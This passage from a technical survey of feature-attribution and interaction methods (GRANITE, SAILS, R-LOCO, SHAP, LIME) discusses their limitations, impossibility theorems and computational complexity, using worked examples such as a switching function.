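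In squared terms, this product falls to 25%, 6% and 2% at depths 1, 2 and 3, a faster decline than the bike-sharing model's. A steep decline therefore doesn't prove that a model follows a few distinct rules.

Herbinger and colleagues name smooth effects as GRANITE's first limitation. To address it, they leave pairwise interactions in the explanation and split only to remove interactions among three or more features. They illustrate this with a function that equals x1 + 0.7·x1·x2 when x3 ≥ 0 and −x1 + 0.7·x1·x4 otherwise. Removing every interaction would take many regions, but one split at x3 = 0 leaves only main effects and one smooth pairwise interaction on each side. For the bike-sharing model, one split between working days and days off separates two interactions between hour and temperature, each of which can be shown in one plot. Warm weather matters most in the afternoon on days off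 and at commuting times on working days.

A harder test was a neural network that predicts the distance between the tip of a simulated robot arm and a target from eight joint angles. Removing all interactions produced eight regions, which meant reading 64 curves, one per feature in each region. Allowing pairwise interactions reduced the regions to four. The interaction between the fifth and eighth joints had opposite signs in two of these regions, so a single global plot of that pair would have mixed the two effects. In the other two regions, the plot of this pair was still unreliable because strong higher-order interactions remained.

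### Curves instead of regions

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) fits smooth curves to the interactions instead of dividing the input space into regions. It divides the range of one feature into intervals, as an ALE plot does, and computes the slope of the model's prediction for each instance within its interval. For the function x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, the slope in x1 is 3·x1² + 0.5·x2. Among instances with nearly the same x1, only the term 0.5·x2 varies, and it comes from the interaction.

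In each interval, SAILS fits an additive model that predicts these slopes from the other features. Each curve in the model estimates how the interaction with one other feature changes along x1, and adding the curves across intervals recovers the interaction. SAILS also checks for simpler forms. If the curves are the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in x1. If they differ only in scale, the interaction is the product of a function of x1 and a function of the other feature. In both cases, one curve is enough to show the interaction's shape.

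In simulations with nine independent features and only pairwise interactions, this sorting was perfect. It became less reliable when features were correlated, and at a correlation of about 0.85, the intervals overlapped too little to check for a product. Adding interactions among three or more features also disrupted the check for products, even for pairs that weren't part of those interactions.

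Heiß and colleagues then studied a boosted-tree model of electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. The model predicts higher consumption when sunlight and temperature are both low or both high. They suggest that lighting and heating raise consumption in the first case, and cooling in the second. The additive fits reproduced the slopes with an average R² of 0.96 on the data used to fit them.

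SAILS therefore solves the problem of smooth interactions when they are pairwise and the features are not strongly correlated. It doesn't handle interactions among more than two features, which GRANITE's splits can remove, so the two methods would complement each other. Heiß and colleagues suggest combining SAILS with GADGET, using trees with a fitted model in each region. They have not yet proved that the fitted curves converge to the components of the decomposition. SAILS also covers only interactions with one chosen feature and does not try to reproduce the model's predictions, so it cannot replace the full account of a prediction.

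### Inside a region and near its edge

A regional plot is still an average, so it can hide rare exceptions. In the earlier variant of the switching function, the rule changes from x1 + x2 to x3 + x4 only when x5 and x6 are both above 0.8. This happens for 1% of inputs, or about 10 in a sample of 1,000, but GRANITE's default minimum is 20 instances per region. The smallest region it could form around the exception might be x5 above 0.8 and x6 above 0.6, where each rule applies half the time. In that region, the partial dependence of x1 again has a slope of ½, which fits none of the instances.

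Instances near a border have the opposite problem, because the explanation can change much more than the model does. The gradual version of the switching function was

g = (½ − x6)·(x1 + x2) + (½ + x6)·(x3 + x4).

The best first split for g is also at x6 = 0. On the left, x6 averages −½, so the regional main effects are x1 and x2. On the right, they are x3 and x4. The regional main effects of f are exactly the same, although g has no jump. We again take x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0.2, x3 = 0.8 and x4 = −0.6, with x6 just below and just above zero.

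| x6 | Output of g | Regional explanation | Sum of regional effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.404 | x1: 0.4, x2: 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.396 | x3: 0.8, x4: −0.6 | 0.2 |

The two outputs are almost equal, and the model gives all four features nearly equal weight at both points, but the explanations have no feature in common. Laberge and colleagues warn that where a tree splits on a feature, a jump in that feature's plotted effect is an artefact of the split, not a jump in the model.

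The disagreement left after the split would distinguish the two functions, since it is zero for f and a quarter of its original value for g. For a single instance, the residual is a warning sign, because the sums miss the output by about 0.2 on either side of the border, half the size of the prediction. Querying the model just across the border would also show that its output barely changes there.

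## Grouping instances by which features matter to them

GADGET and GRANITE search for regions where the model has little interaction. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates), which instead groups instances whose predictions get worse when the same features are missing. The switching function motivated this method because, at the instance used earlier, x3 has a Shapley value of 0.2 even though the model ignores x3 there.

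### How credit leaks in from other regions

Amoukou and Brunel prove that in any model that divides the input space into boxes and applies a different linear formula in each, a feature's Shapley value for an instance can depend on formulas from boxes that do not contain the instance. This can happen even if the features are independent and the analyst computes the Shapley values exactly.

Take a feature l that plays no part in defining the boxes. Box k then adds the following term to its Shapley value:

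a_lk · (x_l − E[X_l]) · W_k,

where a_lk is the feature's coefficient in box k. When the random order behind the Shapley value reaches feature l, some features already have the instance's values and the rest are still random. W_k is the chance that such an input lies in box k, averaged over all orders. The leak consists of the terms for boxes that do not contain the instance. W_k is positive for such a box whenever the features that rule it out may still be unknown.

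In the switching function, W_k is ¼ for the unused rule, so x3 gets 0.8/4 = 0.2. The rule in use has the remaining ¾, so x1 gets only three quarters of its value of 0.4, or 0.3.

Amoukou and Brunel extend the conclusion to neural networks with piecewise linear activations. The regions of such networks usually have slanted borders, which the theorem does not cover, but averaging over unknown features would mix the regions' formulas in the same way. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) similarly shows that, for classifiers, exact Shapley values can be nonzero for a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and zero for one that is relevant.

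### Why LIME fails too

LIME draws random inputs, gives more weight to those near the instance, and fits a linear model to the black box's outputs. One would expect this to find the rule that applies locally. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, explain why the default version for tables often does not. It sorts each feature into four bins and weights the inputs so broadly that distance hardly matters. Each coefficient is then close to

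4/3 · (average output when the feature is in the instance's bin − average output overall).

This is a rescaled main effect, and it contains almost no information about the other features' values. For the switching function at the usual instance, the formula gives 0.17 for both x1 and x2, 0.5 for x3 and −0.5 for x4, so the two features that the model does not use get the largest coefficients in absolute value.

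Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, found that a narrower weighting recovered the local structure of a simple AND function, but they know of no accepted way to choose the width when the right answer is unknown. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that all the coefficients go to zero as the width shrinks and show that some change sign along the way. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the width on a German credit dataset, 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

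### R-LOCO step by step

R-LOCO needs a table of inputs and the corresponding outputs, and works as follows:

1. Train a predictor of the output on all the features. The default is boosted trees.
2. For each feature, train another predictor without it.
3. For every instance and feature, record how much the squared error rises when the feature is missing.
4. Cluster the instances on these lists of error changes. The default algorithm, affinity propagation, chooses the number of clusters itself.
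5. Give every instance the average error changes of its cluster.

If the features are independent and the predictors are perfect, the predictor without feature j returns the average output over that feature's values. The change in error is then the square of the feature's full effect. The table compares the methods at the usual instance, assuming the clusters separate the two rules exactly.

| Feature | Value | Shapley value | LIME, broad weighting | Error change at x | R-LOCO score |
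|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1/3 |
| x2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1/3 |
| x3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | −0.6 | −0.15 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 1/3 |

R-LOCO correctly gives x3 and x4 scores of zero. But its scores add up to 1, while the prediction is 0.6, and they would be the same for every instance with x6 ≤ 0, even one where x1 is zero. They measure how much accuracy a predictor loses in this cluster without a given feature, whereas a decomposition gives the amounts that add up to this prediction. R-LOCO also cannot show whether x4 raised or lowered the output, because squared errors have no sign.

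A second theorem is that if a cluster lies entirely inside one box, its scores depend only on that box's formula. The proof covers only features that do not define the boxes. The switch is an exception because its error change, (x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)²/4, involves both rules. If some members of a cluster come from other boxes, the scores are off in proportion to the share of those members.

Because R-LOCO never queries the black box, it can explain a model that an analyst cannot access. But it describes the retrained predictors, which may have learned something different from the black box. It can also understate the importance of correlated features. If two columns are identical, removing either one does not reduce accuracy, so both get a score of zero. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* reduces the dependence on a single fit by measuring importance near an instance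 across all models that are almost as good as the best.

R-LOCO assigns a new instance to the cluster with the smallest sum of distances between the instance's feature values and those of the cluster's members. As written, this rule favours small clusters, because they have fewer distances to add. Once trained, however, R-LOCO explains instances quickly. On the California housing data, training took 33.5 seconds and explaining the test instances took 0.03 seconds, compared with totals of 20.7 seconds for SHAP and 34.7 for LIME.

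### Finding the active features

Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on three functions with independent features, averaging over 50 runs. The first was the switching function, and the second also switches between two rules, but with squares and square roots in them. The third has two switches and products of features inside each region. For each instance with k active features, they counted how many of those features were among the k with the highest scores, ignoring signs and leaving out the switches.

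| Method | Switching function | Curved effects | Interactions inside regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering on feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Global score (LOCO) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

LIME's 53% on the switching function is expected from Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, because an inactive feature is about as likely as an active one to have a large coefficient. The 41% for Shapley values is harder to explain. By the first theorem, an active feature gets ¾ of its value and an inactive one gets ¼, so ranking exact values by size would put active features in about 80% of the top two places. The share given to inactive features therefore explains only the errors in the other 20%, and the rest of the shortfall must come from how the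 test estimated or ranked the values.

R-LOCO's results depend mostly on its clusters. When features interact inside the regions, giving it the true regions raises its score from 67% to 94%, while clustering on error changes is barely better than clustering on feature values. Clustering on error changes has a clearer advantage on the switching function. A decision tree fitted to R-LOCO's clusters split first on x6 at zero, whereas a tree fitted to the clusters of feature values split first on x5, which the model never uses. The number of clusters made little difference on this function, as clustering with K-means gave scores of 96% to 98% for anything from 2 to 20 clusters.

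The comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is to use each instance's error changes without clustering them. With perfect predictors, these changes are zero for x3 and x4 whenever x6 ≤ 0, so this baseline would identify the active features every time. Clustering could still help by smoothing errors in the predictors and giving x1 a score at instances where its own error change happens to be zero.

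Bladen and colleagues' method, CLIQUE, measures error changes for each instance without clusters. It replaces the feature's value with 25 values spread over its range and averages the change in prediction error. They tested it on a similar function, which equals v1 when v3 is above zero and v2 otherwise, plus a little noise. After each method's largest score was scaled to 1, the average size of v1's scores where v1 has no effect was 0.04 for CLIQUE, 0.17 for SHAP and 0.28 for LIME. They caution that this comparison does not rank the methods in general, and that crediting an inactive feature is "not inherently a flaw".

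### Masking features in real data

With real data nobody knows which features are active, so Amoukou and Brunel used a masking test. They trained boosted trees on the Diabetes and California housing datasets, set each instance's highest-scoring features to zero, and measured how much the prediction error changed. They then did the same with the lowest-scoring features. If an explanation is good, masking the highest-scoring features should increase the error a lot, and masking the lowest-scoring ones should increase it only a little.

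On the Diabetes data, R-LOCO did best and FD-Trees came second. Clustering instances by their SHAP values and averaging within the clusters did not improve on ordinary SHAP. On the California data, R-LOCO was best at choosing the top three features and the least important ones, while FD-Trees did slightly better when more of the top features were masked. Amoukou and Brunel presented R-LOCO at NeurIPS in 2025, before Herbinger and colleagues published GRANITE, so the test does not include GRANITE.

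These results support using R-LOCO to identify which features accuracy depends on, which is what it is designed to measure. The test is less suitable for SHAP, which explains the output whether or not it is accurate. Setting a feature to zero can also create an impossible input. For example, unless the analyst centred the data first, a latitude of zero is on the equator, far from California.

### When squared errors hide a difference

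Amoukou and Brunel give an example where their clustering fails, the function x2·sgn(x1), which equals x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative. If both features are symmetric around zero, the best prediction after removing either one is zero. Removing x1 or x2 therefore raises the squared error by x2² whether x1 is positive or negative, so the clustering cannot separate the two cases.

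As a remedy, they suggest adding the signed difference between the full prediction and the prediction without the feature. This difference is x2 under the first rule and −x2 under the second, so they conclude that a clustering algorithm could easily tell the rules apart.

But x2 can be positive or negative. The inputs (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5) follow different rules, yet both have an output of −0.5, squared changes of 0.25 and signed differences of −0.5. The signed version therefore separates inputs by the sign of their output rather than by the rule they follow. Adding the value of the interaction, which they suggest for future work, would not help here either, because the interaction is the whole function and also equals −0.5 at both inputs.

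The output rises with x2 under the first rule and falls under the second. GADGET compares whole ICE curves, so it would find the split at x1 = 0. R-LOCO's scores would be the same with or without this split, because the average error changes are the same on both sides. A user would therefore not learn from those scores that raising x2 has opposite effects in the two groups.

### Credit relative to a reference

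The 0.2 for x3 need not be a mistake if it is read as part of how this prediction differs from a typical one. Merrick and Taly (2019) argue for this reading of Shapley values in *The Explanation Game*. They prove that, under the marginal rule, a Shapley value is the average of the values obtained by comparing the instance with one reference input at a time.

For an instance with x6 ≤ 0, the credit for x3 comes only from reference inputs with x6 > 0. When the instance is compared with one of these, x3 gets half the difference between its values in the two inputs, and this credit averages 0.4. When the reference input also has x6 ≤ 0, x3 gets no credit. Half the reference inputs are of each kind, so the overall average is 0.2.

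Merrick and Taly also prove that a feature gets zero credit if changing it never affects the model's output. When features are independent, Shapley values therefore satisfy Amoukou and Brunel's principle that irrelevant features should get no credit, as long as "irrelevant" means irrelevant for every input. They violate the principle only if "irrelevant" means irrelevant at the instance being explained, a stricter requirement that is not among the Shapley axioms.

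The defence does not justify reporting only the average. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing references that fit the question, such as accepted applications when explaining why a lender rejected someone. They also group reference inputs that produce similar explanations. For one person in the Adult income data, the attribution to capital gains averaged −0.03 across all references but −0.70 within a cluster containing 4.4% of them. For the switching function, such clusters could separate the comparisons where x3 matters from those where it does not.

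*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) instead gives more weight to references near the instance. On a very warm day in a bike-rental dataset, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value, while Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one. Rentals rise with temperature overall but fall slightly among days about as warm as this one. In the switching function, x3 would get no credit if the references had x6 close to −0.5. Neighbourhood SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output nearby, and they all shrink to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, so the user still has to choose its size.

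## What the proposals share and where they differ

The six proposals all respond to the same problem. Averaging over the data hides the interactions in a single prediction. The table compares the proposals on six questions and uses d for the number of features.

| | Complete list | Low-order fit | iSHAP | SPEX | GADGET, GRANITE | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces a left-out feature | Values from other data rows | Nothing (the fit uses real rows) | Values from other data rows | A placeholder | Values from rows in the same region | Nothing (a new predictor does without it) |
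| Do the parts sum to f(x)? | Yes | Up to a residual | Yes | Up to a residual | Up to a residual | No |
| Which instances share an explanation | All share the component functions | All share the fitted functions | None | None | Those in the same region | Those in the same cluster |
| Interactions | Each has its own term | Pairs have terms, larger ones are in the residual | Part of a group's value | The strongest have terms | Splits remove most of them | Count in full for every feature involved |
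| Model calls | 2^d averages per instance, far fewer for trees | One per data row | One batch for the pair tests, plus an average for each group tried | About 43,000 for 1,000 words | About d·N² for N sampled rows (GRANITE) | None beyond the recorded outputs |
| Does it predict the effect of a small change in x? | The functions do, their values at x do not | If the residual barely changes near x | No | Only for removing inputs | If little interaction is left in the region | No |

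An exact sum is a weaker reason to prefer a method than it seems, because the values may not show how the output responds to a small change in x. The complete list of values at x sums to the prediction, but it was identical for the switching function and its gradual counterpart, which respond differently to such a change. A regional plot may differ slightly from the prediction but still show correctly which way the output will move.

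The row on shared explanations identifies which explanations a user can check against other instances. If a region's plot shows that the output rises with temperature, a user can test this on any other instance in the region. An iSHAP group for one day of bike rentals applies only to that day, so predictions for other days cannot contradict it.

### Sorting by distribution and interaction

Fumagalli and colleagues classify explanations by two choices, which give nine combinations. The first is the replacement rule (baseline, marginal or conditional), which determines how strongly the feature distribution influences the result. The second is whether a feature's effect includes none of its interactions (pure), a share of them (partial) or all of them (full). Partial dependence is marginal and pure, the usual SHAP values are marginal and partial, and a step along an ICE curve is baseline and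 full.

One of their experiments shows how much the choice matters. The model is 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, and it does not use a fourth feature, x4. All four features are standard normal, every pair has the same correlation, and the instance has the value 1 for each feature. At a correlation of 0.9, the formulas give x4 a conditional pure effect of about 6.4, almost the same as the 6.5 for each of the other three, although its marginal pure effect is zero. The conditional full effect of x1 is only about 0.14, because the other features nearly determine its value.

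The choice also affects how much computation is needed. Computing a feature's pure or full effect requires two values of v, while computing its exact Shapley value can require 2^d. This is why GRANITE compares pure and full effects when it searches for regions. Reducing the difference between the two effects also brings the Shapley value closer to both.

The complete list consists of pure effects, usually computed under the marginal rule. In iSHAP, the value of a group is its joint pure effect, and the Shapley values among the groups are partial effects. SPEX uses a baseline and searches for Fourier coefficients, which are rescaled partial effects. For example, in the phrase "not very bad", "not" and "bad" have an interaction of 6 and all three words have an interaction of 2, so the coefficient for "not" and "bad" is 6/4 + 2/8 = 1.75. GADGET and GRANITE look for regions in which the choice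 between pure and full effects hardly matters.

The other two fit less well. Under Hooker's condition, low-order fits average over real data, as the conditional rule does, but attribute nothing to unused features, as the marginal rule does. R-LOCO retrains a predictor without the feature, which Gevaert and Saeys's broader framework counts as a way to remove it. A perfectly retrained predictor returns the expected output given the remaining features, so R-LOCO comes close to a conditional full effect, measured on squared errors.

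The scheme of nine combinations does not include regions, because it takes the reference distribution as given. GRANITE adds them by restricting that distribution to a region. Herbinger and colleagues show that VINE, REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees are special cases of GRANITE that differ in which explanations they bring into agreement.

The scheme also gives little information about behaviour near x. Under the marginal and conditional rules, every effect is a weighted sum of component values at x, so none can distinguish the switching function from its gradual counterpart at x6 = −0.5. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that they cover LIME only partly and do not cover counterfactual explanations, which look for a nearby input with a different prediction. The full effect relative to a baseline can still distinguish the two functions if the analyst chooses the baseline well. With a baseline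 of x6 = −0.4, the full effect of x6 is the output at −0.5 minus the output at −0.4, which is 0 for the switching function and 0.04 for the gradual one.

### Why an attribution need not reveal the slope

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove, in the main theorem of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, that this difficulty affects the whole class of methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the reference distribution. When a linear method is applied to a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the instance.

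The theorem requires the reference distribution to put some probability outside the interval around x_j that interests the user, and a single training row there is enough. It also requires a model class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as x_j increases. The user may apply any test to the attributions. Its sensitivity is the lowest rate at which it detects a falling model, and its specificity is the lowest rate at which it recognises a rising one. The theorem states that

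specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin toss does just as well.

We can see why from a model that uses only one feature, x_j. The two properties fix the attribution of x_j at f(x) minus the average output. Suppose x_j = 0, and compare two models whose outputs near 0 are x_j and −x_j. Both output 0 at x_j = 0. Their outputs far from 0 are unconstrained, so we can choose them to make both averages −1. The attribution of x_j is then 1 in both models, although near 0 the output increases with x_j in one and decreases in the other.

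These two models contain no interactions, so listing every interaction would not help. The main effect at x is 1 for both, and iSHAP would put x_j in a group by itself with the same value. The component function helps because it shows the slope at 0. Low-order fits and regional plots therefore avoid the problem to the extent that they give the user curves and omit little that changes near x.

SPEX avoids the problem for a different reason. It only keeps or hides each input, so its terms estimate the effect of doing that, not of replacing a word with a similar one. The theorem does not apply to R-LOCO, which is neither complete nor linear. R-LOCO still fails at this task because it gives the same scores to both halves of x2·sgn(x1), even though their slopes are opposite.

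To check whether the worst-case theorem matters for trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tested whether the attributions could predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

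Users do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly near x. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Then n random queries never raise a false alarm and detect the change with probability

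1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n.

If ε is a twentieth of L·δ, 22 queries give a 90% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Their example takes about 20,000 queries for ten pixels.

### Later impossibility results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related theorem showing that single-feature attributions fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while group attributions succeed. It contrasts this with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which it describes as a result about highly non-linear models. The two results differ less than this description suggests, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires a rich class of possible models but its counterexamples can be very simple. The success of group attributions supports explaining interacting features together, as iSHAP does, but does not show that iSHAP's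 search finds the right groups.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use a different test. They start with all the models that would give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this reduces the set's ability to fit random labels, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory. By this test, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function.

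The conclusion about gradients is consistent with the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. The gradient at x gives the slope at that point, but if the function can fluctuate freely, the slope reveals almost nothing about the output a short distance away.

Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees, and gradients for functions with limited slope and curvature. Another remedy is to guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of x. This favours regional explanations, if the developer also reports how much interaction is left in each region. GRANITE estimates this from a sample, which is weaker than a guarantee. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine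 that local explanations in their current form would be appropriate under it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns stability across models instead. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. Equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated set, so a ranking that is faithful to each model cannot stay the same for all of them. This matters more to users of R-LOCO, which trains new predictors and may get different ones each time, than to someone explaining one fixed model.

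### When the global task is harder

Both kinds of task can also be hard to compute. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares local and global versions of several tasks for classifiers. The main task is to find the smallest sufficient reason, where a sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the others take. The definition also applies to the switching function, whose output at the usual instance stays at 0.6 as long as x1, x2 and x6 keep their values. {1,2,6} is therefore a local sufficient reason, and these are exactly the features in the active rule. A global sufficient reason must work for every instance, so here it contains all five features the function ever uses.

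For linear classifiers, the global task is harder. Each feature's weight and value give its exact contribution to one prediction, so an algorithm can find the smallest local set in polynomial time. The global version is coNP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

For decision trees the order is reversed, since the global task takes polynomial time but the local one is NP-complete. For neural networks both tasks are hard, but the local one belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. The global task is easier because a function has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which an algorithm can find by discarding unnecessary features in any order. A single instance can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, and finding the smallest means searching among them.

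Whether the local or global question is harder also depends on the task. For neural networks, checking whether changing one feature alone can alter a given prediction is easy, but checking this for all inputs is coNP-complete. For all three kinds of model, counting the ways of filling in the other features that preserve a prediction belongs to the same complexity class locally and globally.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) extends the comparison to sets of features that preserve a prediction with at least a chosen probability. For example, the AND of two fair coins is 0 at the toss (1,0), where the first coin is heads and the second is tails. The output is 0 with probability ¾ when neither coin is known, but with probability ½ when only the first is known to be heads. Because fixing another feature can lower the probability in this way, an algorithm that discards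 features one at a time can stop at the wrong set.

Averaged over all tosses, the probability of matching the output never falls as more coins become known. It rises from ⅝ with no coins to ¾ with one and 1 with both. Because this probability never falls, the algorithm finds a minimal global set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, if the distribution comes from a finite dataset. Even with such a distribution, the local task is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. However, the minimal global set is no longer unique, and some functions have exponentially many of them.

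None of these results is about additive decompositions, though *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. For decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, baseline and marginal Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, while conditional ones are NP-hard to compute if the distribution comes from a dataset. For neural networks, even baseline values are hard to compute. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the replacement rule and the type of model.

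Marzouk and colleagues also find that global Shapley values are often tractable when local ones are. But their global value is the signed average of a feature's local values, which under the marginal rule is zero for every feature if the features are independent. Its tractability is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a useful global summary needs.

Even a model without interactions can be hard to explain. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports that Shapley values for an additive model that predicts a number can be computed in polynomial time if each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, but that computing them exactly is intractable in general if the model turns the sum into a yes-or-no decision. Low-order fits usually describe a number, such as a probability or a score, so they avoid this problem if the user wants to explain that number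 and not the decision.

### Why the results do not give a ranking

The experiments behind the six proposals mostly use functions that suit the method being tested. iSHAP's test functions have groups of features that never overlap, R-LOCO's switch between rules at a threshold, and several of GADGET's change abruptly. On R-LOCO's switching function, iSHAP's only correct partition is a single group of five features. On a smooth product such as x1·x2, GADGET needs many regions, but iSHAP needs only one pair. The results show that each method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often trained models meet those assumptions.

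Real data would be a fairer test if the papers used more of it. Bike rental data appear in the work on complete decompositions, iSHAP, GADGET, FD-Trees and GRANITE. Herbinger and colleagues report GRANITE's remaining disagreement for three types of model, but all three predict bike rentals. Several methods find this dataset's unusually clear interaction between the hour and the working-day indicator. This is good evidence that the interaction exists, but weak evidence of how well the methods would find less obvious ones.

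The scores also measure different things. SPEX's R² is computed on texts with about half their words hidden, iSHAP's R² is computed on mixtures of two instances, and TreeHFD's error is computed on real rows. R-LOCO's score counts active features. Gevaert and Saeys cite studies in which the best explanation depends on the quality metric used. They add that axioms do not resolve this, because methods that satisfy the same axioms can produce contradictory explanations in practice.

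Bilodeau and colleagues' experiment suggests a common test: an analyst could use each method to predict how the output changes when one feature moves by a stated amount, then query the model to check. They applied it to SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, but not to lists of interactions, feature groups or regions. The test would suit users who want to act on a model's prediction, but it would be unfair to methods that only aim to explain how that prediction differs from the average.

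Of the six proposals, only iSHAP appears to include a user study, which measured how interpretable and trustworthy people found the explanations. Archipelago's scores for phrases in film reviews agreed well with human ratings, but that comparison tests whether the scores match people's reading of a phrase, which may differ from how the model processes it.

Some indirect evidence favours rules over lists of numbers. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite three studies (Ribeiro and others, Dhurandhar and others, and Yin and Neubig) as showing that sufficient or contrastive reasons improved people's predictions more than additive explanations did. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change would alter the prediction. Regions are also defined by rules, but their users have to read plots too. For the robot-arm model, GRANITE's eight regions came with 64 curves, and nobody has tested whether people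 can use that many to predict what the model will do.
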